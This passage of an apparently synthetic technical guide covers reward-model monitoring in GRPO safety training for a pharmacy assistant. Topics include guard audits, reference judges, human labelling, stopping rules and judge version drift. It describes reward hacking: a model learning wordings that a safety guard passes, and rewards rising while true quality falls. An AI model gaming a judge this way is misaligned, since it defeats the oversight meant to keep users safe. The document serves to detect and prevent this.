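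Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. Jev had passed 60 of these with high confidence, but Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, had labelled them unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of those 60, with an interval of 5% to 23%. Lee and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard overstated how much harm Jev passed in these runs by seven- to ninefold.

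The human labels were uncertain too. Agreement between the two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If one annotator's harmful label is enough to count a response as harmful, the share rises from 13.3% to 33.3%. No confident miss had a harmful label from both annotators. Many of these responses were probably borderline, and a written policy with definitions and examples might have settled some of them.

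Ten of the responses that Jev confidently passed were harmful by the final label. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of them, and the two stronger models mentioned earlier flagged only one. Eight of the ten were among the 60 responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged, but both Jev and Qwen3Guard had rated the other two safe. An audit that only checks disagreements between judges would miss those two. The pharmacy's sample should include answers that every judge passed, with more full answers than refusals, because refusals are common and rarely harmful.

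The audit supports fewer conclusions than the training measurements might suggest. It covered only the end of training, so it can't confirm that passed harm fell. It also included only 34 responses about health and none from the binary or WildGuard runs. The wider study was limited to small models, one training algorithm and updates to a small set of added weights. Most designs had only two seeds, and there was no binary run on Qwen. Most of the criteria for passing or failing a run were set after the results were known, and only the rule for choosing the confidence threshold was fixed in advance.

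*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a reason to trust the trend in a judge's scores even when their level is wrong. A fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores up or down together, so it can't explain why one judge's scores fall while another's rise. This argument doesn't hold if the bias changes during training. In the WildGuard runs, Qwen3Guard's error rate changed because the trained model began producing a type of response that Qwen3Guard often misjudged.

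### What to log

The pharmacy should save every rollout with its prompt, reward, and the guard's verdict and probability, along with the versions of the guard and the written policy. It can rescore old rollouts if it discovers a problem with a judge. *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used Hugging Face training library, lists other measures that the library records, including response length, the share of groups whose rewards are all equal, and entropy, which is low when the model's choice of words becomes predictable. The library records the KL divergence only if β isn't zero, and the default is zero.

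These measures can show that something has changed, but they don't identify harm. The pharmacy also needs to track the refusal rates on allowed and on forbidden questions, the number of flags under each rule, and the share of invalid verdicts. A sudden drop in flags under Rule B might mean that the assistant has stopped explaining covert medication, or that it has found a wording the guard passes. Reading a few passed answers to covert-medication prompts is the quickest way to tell.

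The training reward is a poor guide to when a run should end. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments on medical answers that Gupta and Joshi reviewed. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models that had no part in the reward checked the model being trained. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward was still at or near its highest point at the end, but the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

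Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. They give the trained model the grading criteria, sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and measure how much less likely those responses become when the criteria are removed from the prompt. This gap shrinks as the model learns the criteria. In all four main runs, changes in the gap followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's best score. The pharmacy could use its written policy in place of the criteria. But these experiments rewarded good answers to medical and science questions, not compliance with safety rules, so the gap should only supplement the other checks.

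### Two reference judges and a human sample

A reference judge is useful only if its mistakes differ from the guard's. The pharmacy can test this by running each candidate judge on the violations the guard missed in the audit. If a candidate misses most of them too, it will also miss many of the cases that matter during training. The pharmacy should add some responses that refuse and then comply, since both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard misjudged responses of that form.

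Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Choosing judges from different model families or changing the prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. Once the pharmacy has two reference judges with different weaknesses, it will probably learn more by paying pharmacists to read responses than by adding a third judge.

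Human labels can also correct the level that a reference judge reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula, which in the notation of the guard audit is

true violation rate = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

where *r* is the share of violations that the judge catches and *f* is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose a reference judge flags 3% of the assistant's responses, with *r* at 90% and *f* at 2%. The estimated violation rate is 1 / 88, or 1.1%. If *f* is really 2.5%, the estimate falls to 0.6%.

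This sensitivity is a serious problem late in training, when violations are rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the labelled sample is small, and biased when the sample doesn't resemble the responses being judged. Error rates measured before training may therefore be wrong for the trained assistant. The pharmacists need to label some responses from each checkpoint whose estimate they want to correct this way.

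People alone would take too long to measure the trend. To reliably detect a fall in missed violations from 2% to 1% of responses, the pharmacists would have to label roughly 2,300 random responses from each of the two periods, which would take about 77 hours at a minute per label. It is more practical for the reference judges to track the trend while the pharmacists check the level of missed violations and look for new kinds of violation.

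Suppose the pharmacy pauses every 50 steps to label 100 responses. If 1% of all responses are missed violations, a random sample would contain only one on average. A better sample might contain 40 responses that the guard passed and a reference judge flagged, 40 full answers that every judge passed, and 20 responses that the guard was unsure about. The pharmacists should see these in random order without the verdicts. They should also label some early and late responses together at the end, so that a gradual change in their standards doesn't look like a change in the assistant. To estimate an overall rate, the pharmacy has to weight each group's rate by that group's share of all responses.

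### Choosing a checkpoint and deciding when to stop

The final checkpoint isn't always the best. In one of Lee and colleagues' Llama runs with Jev's probability, HarmBench requests succeeded 3.3% of the time at step 100, 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. In a run with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the rate went from 73.0% to 1.7% to 7.7%. The pharmacy should therefore save several checkpoints and compare their safety, refusals and accuracy about medicines. It should then test the chosen checkpoint on new prompts, because the best of several noisy results is probably partly due to luck.

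It is easier to stop a run on fair grounds if the pharmacy writes down the grounds before training:

| Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| Passed harm clearly increases according to either reference judge | Pause and read the responses behind the increase |
| The reward rises for two checks, but neither reference judge finds an improvement | Stop and return to the best earlier checkpoint |
| Refusals of allowed questions exceed a set limit | Pause and adjust the refusal penalty or the mix of prompts |
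| The guard regularly passes a new kind of violation | Correct the guard or the written policy, repeat the audit, and resume from a checkpoint without that pattern |

Repeated checks will sometimes raise a false alarm. In a 300-step run, the pharmacy would compare five later periods with the first 50 steps, using two judges, which makes ten comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant increase when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22%. A person should therefore check any apparent increase before the pharmacy abandons the run.

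Lee and colleagues pass a run only if the whole 95% interval for the change in passed harm is below zero, and they send the run to people for review if the interval includes zero. This review is sensible because a small sample can easily hide an increase. But if passed harm was already high in the first 50 steps, a significant fall may still leave more than the pharmacy can accept, so the pharmacy needs a maximum amount as well as a downward trend.

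### When the guard changes

A guard can become less accurate even if its weights stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it "judge drift" when a fixed judge comes to agree less with human standards as the cases or the application's policies change. Training changes the cases, because the assistant's answers at step 300 differ from those in the first audit. To tell whether the assistant or a judge has changed, the pharmacy can regularly rescore the same old responses. If the scores change, then the judge, its prompt or its software has changed.

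Commercial judges can change without the customer doing anything. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that applications relying on its scores may need recalibration. With a reward like the one in TARS, which gives full reward to any response with a harm score below 0.1, an upgrade could move many responses across that threshold. A developer should use a fixed version for the whole run if the provider offers one, and otherwise save the scores.

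Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show that upgrading a judge model can change how widely its scores are spread as well as how lenient it is. They had old and new versions of three open models score machine learning research proposals. One new version was mostly more lenient than its predecessor. Another scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than its predecessor had. The new version of Mistral Small gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote a different explanation for each.

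If a new version shifts every score by the same amount, GRPO's advantages within a group stay the same, though a confidence threshold or a binary reward may need adjusting. A change in the order of the scores is more serious, because training may start to reinforce responses it previously discouraged. If nearly all scores become equal, most groups lose their training signal. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls to tell these cases apart before a new version goes into use. The pharmacy would have to run it on its own responses, because Mistral Small's scores did not collapse in the same way when the model reviewed code.

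Lee and colleagues had a milder case when a new version of Jev appeared. They rescored all of their test items and found that the two versions agreed on 98–99% of them, while confident misses went from 30 to 29. They recommend repeating both the offline tests and the training measurements after an update, and starting the whole process again for a different guard. Each of their runs used a single version, but all of the Llama runs with Jev used the old one and all of the Qwen runs used the new one, so the results can't fully separate the effect of the version from that of the model.

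### When the written policy changes

The pharmacy should treat the guard with an edited policy as a new judge, even if the guard's weights are the same. The verdict depends on both the guard and the policy text, and a guard's verdicts don't always reflect an edit, as Li and colleagues found with DynaGuard. The old audit is also out of date because some of its labels are now wrong. For example, the pharmacists correctly labelled advice to add a cold remedy to a painkiller as safe under the old definition, but it can be a violation under the new one, which is based on active ingredients.

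The policy needs version control for the same reason. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a system for checking software agents, keeps the active policy fixed and edits a separate copy. It compares the two versions' verdicts and adopts the edited version only if it meets set standards for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. The pharmacy could do the same with saved rollouts, asking pharmacists to read every response whose verdict changes and a sample of those whose verdict should have changed but didn't.

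This comparison covers the guard but not the assistant, which was already trained under the old policy. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how fully training can move a policy into a model's weights. It trains a model without the policy in its prompt to predict the same next words as a copy that has the policy. After 50 steps on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average success rate of harmful requests on four benchmarks fell from 31.5% to 7.0%, even though the trained model answered without seeing the policy. If someone edits the policy, the guard's verdicts can change immediately, but the assistant's answers stay the same until it is retrained.

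With GRPO, a new permission can be much harder to teach than a stricter rule. An assistant that recommends the cold remedy will probably sometimes suggest asking a pharmacist instead, and under the new policy that response gets a higher reward. But suppose the pharmacy allows covert medication when a doctor has approved it, and the assistant has learned to refuse every such question. All eight responses in a group are refusals, and the guard passes them all, so their rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal. A penalty for refusing doesn't help, because it lowers all eight rewards by the same amount.

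The pharmacy could restart from a checkpoint that still answers some of these questions, or train the assistant on a few written examples first. It could also try Wu and colleagues' method, which compares the two copies' predictions word by word and so can provide a signal even when every sampled response is a refusal. The copy with the new policy in its prompt would have to come from before the old training, or it might refuse too. Wu and colleagues haven't tested the method on replacing one policy with another, and they list policy versions as future work.

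To check the retrained assistant, the pharmacy needs questions whose correct answer has changed and similar ones whose answer hasn't. For the new permission, it could pair a question from a daughter whose father's doctor has approved hiding his tablets with the same question from a daughter who has no such approval. Pharmacists rather than the guard should label the answers from before and after retraining, because the guard may have misapplied the exemption and trained the assistant to make the same mistake.
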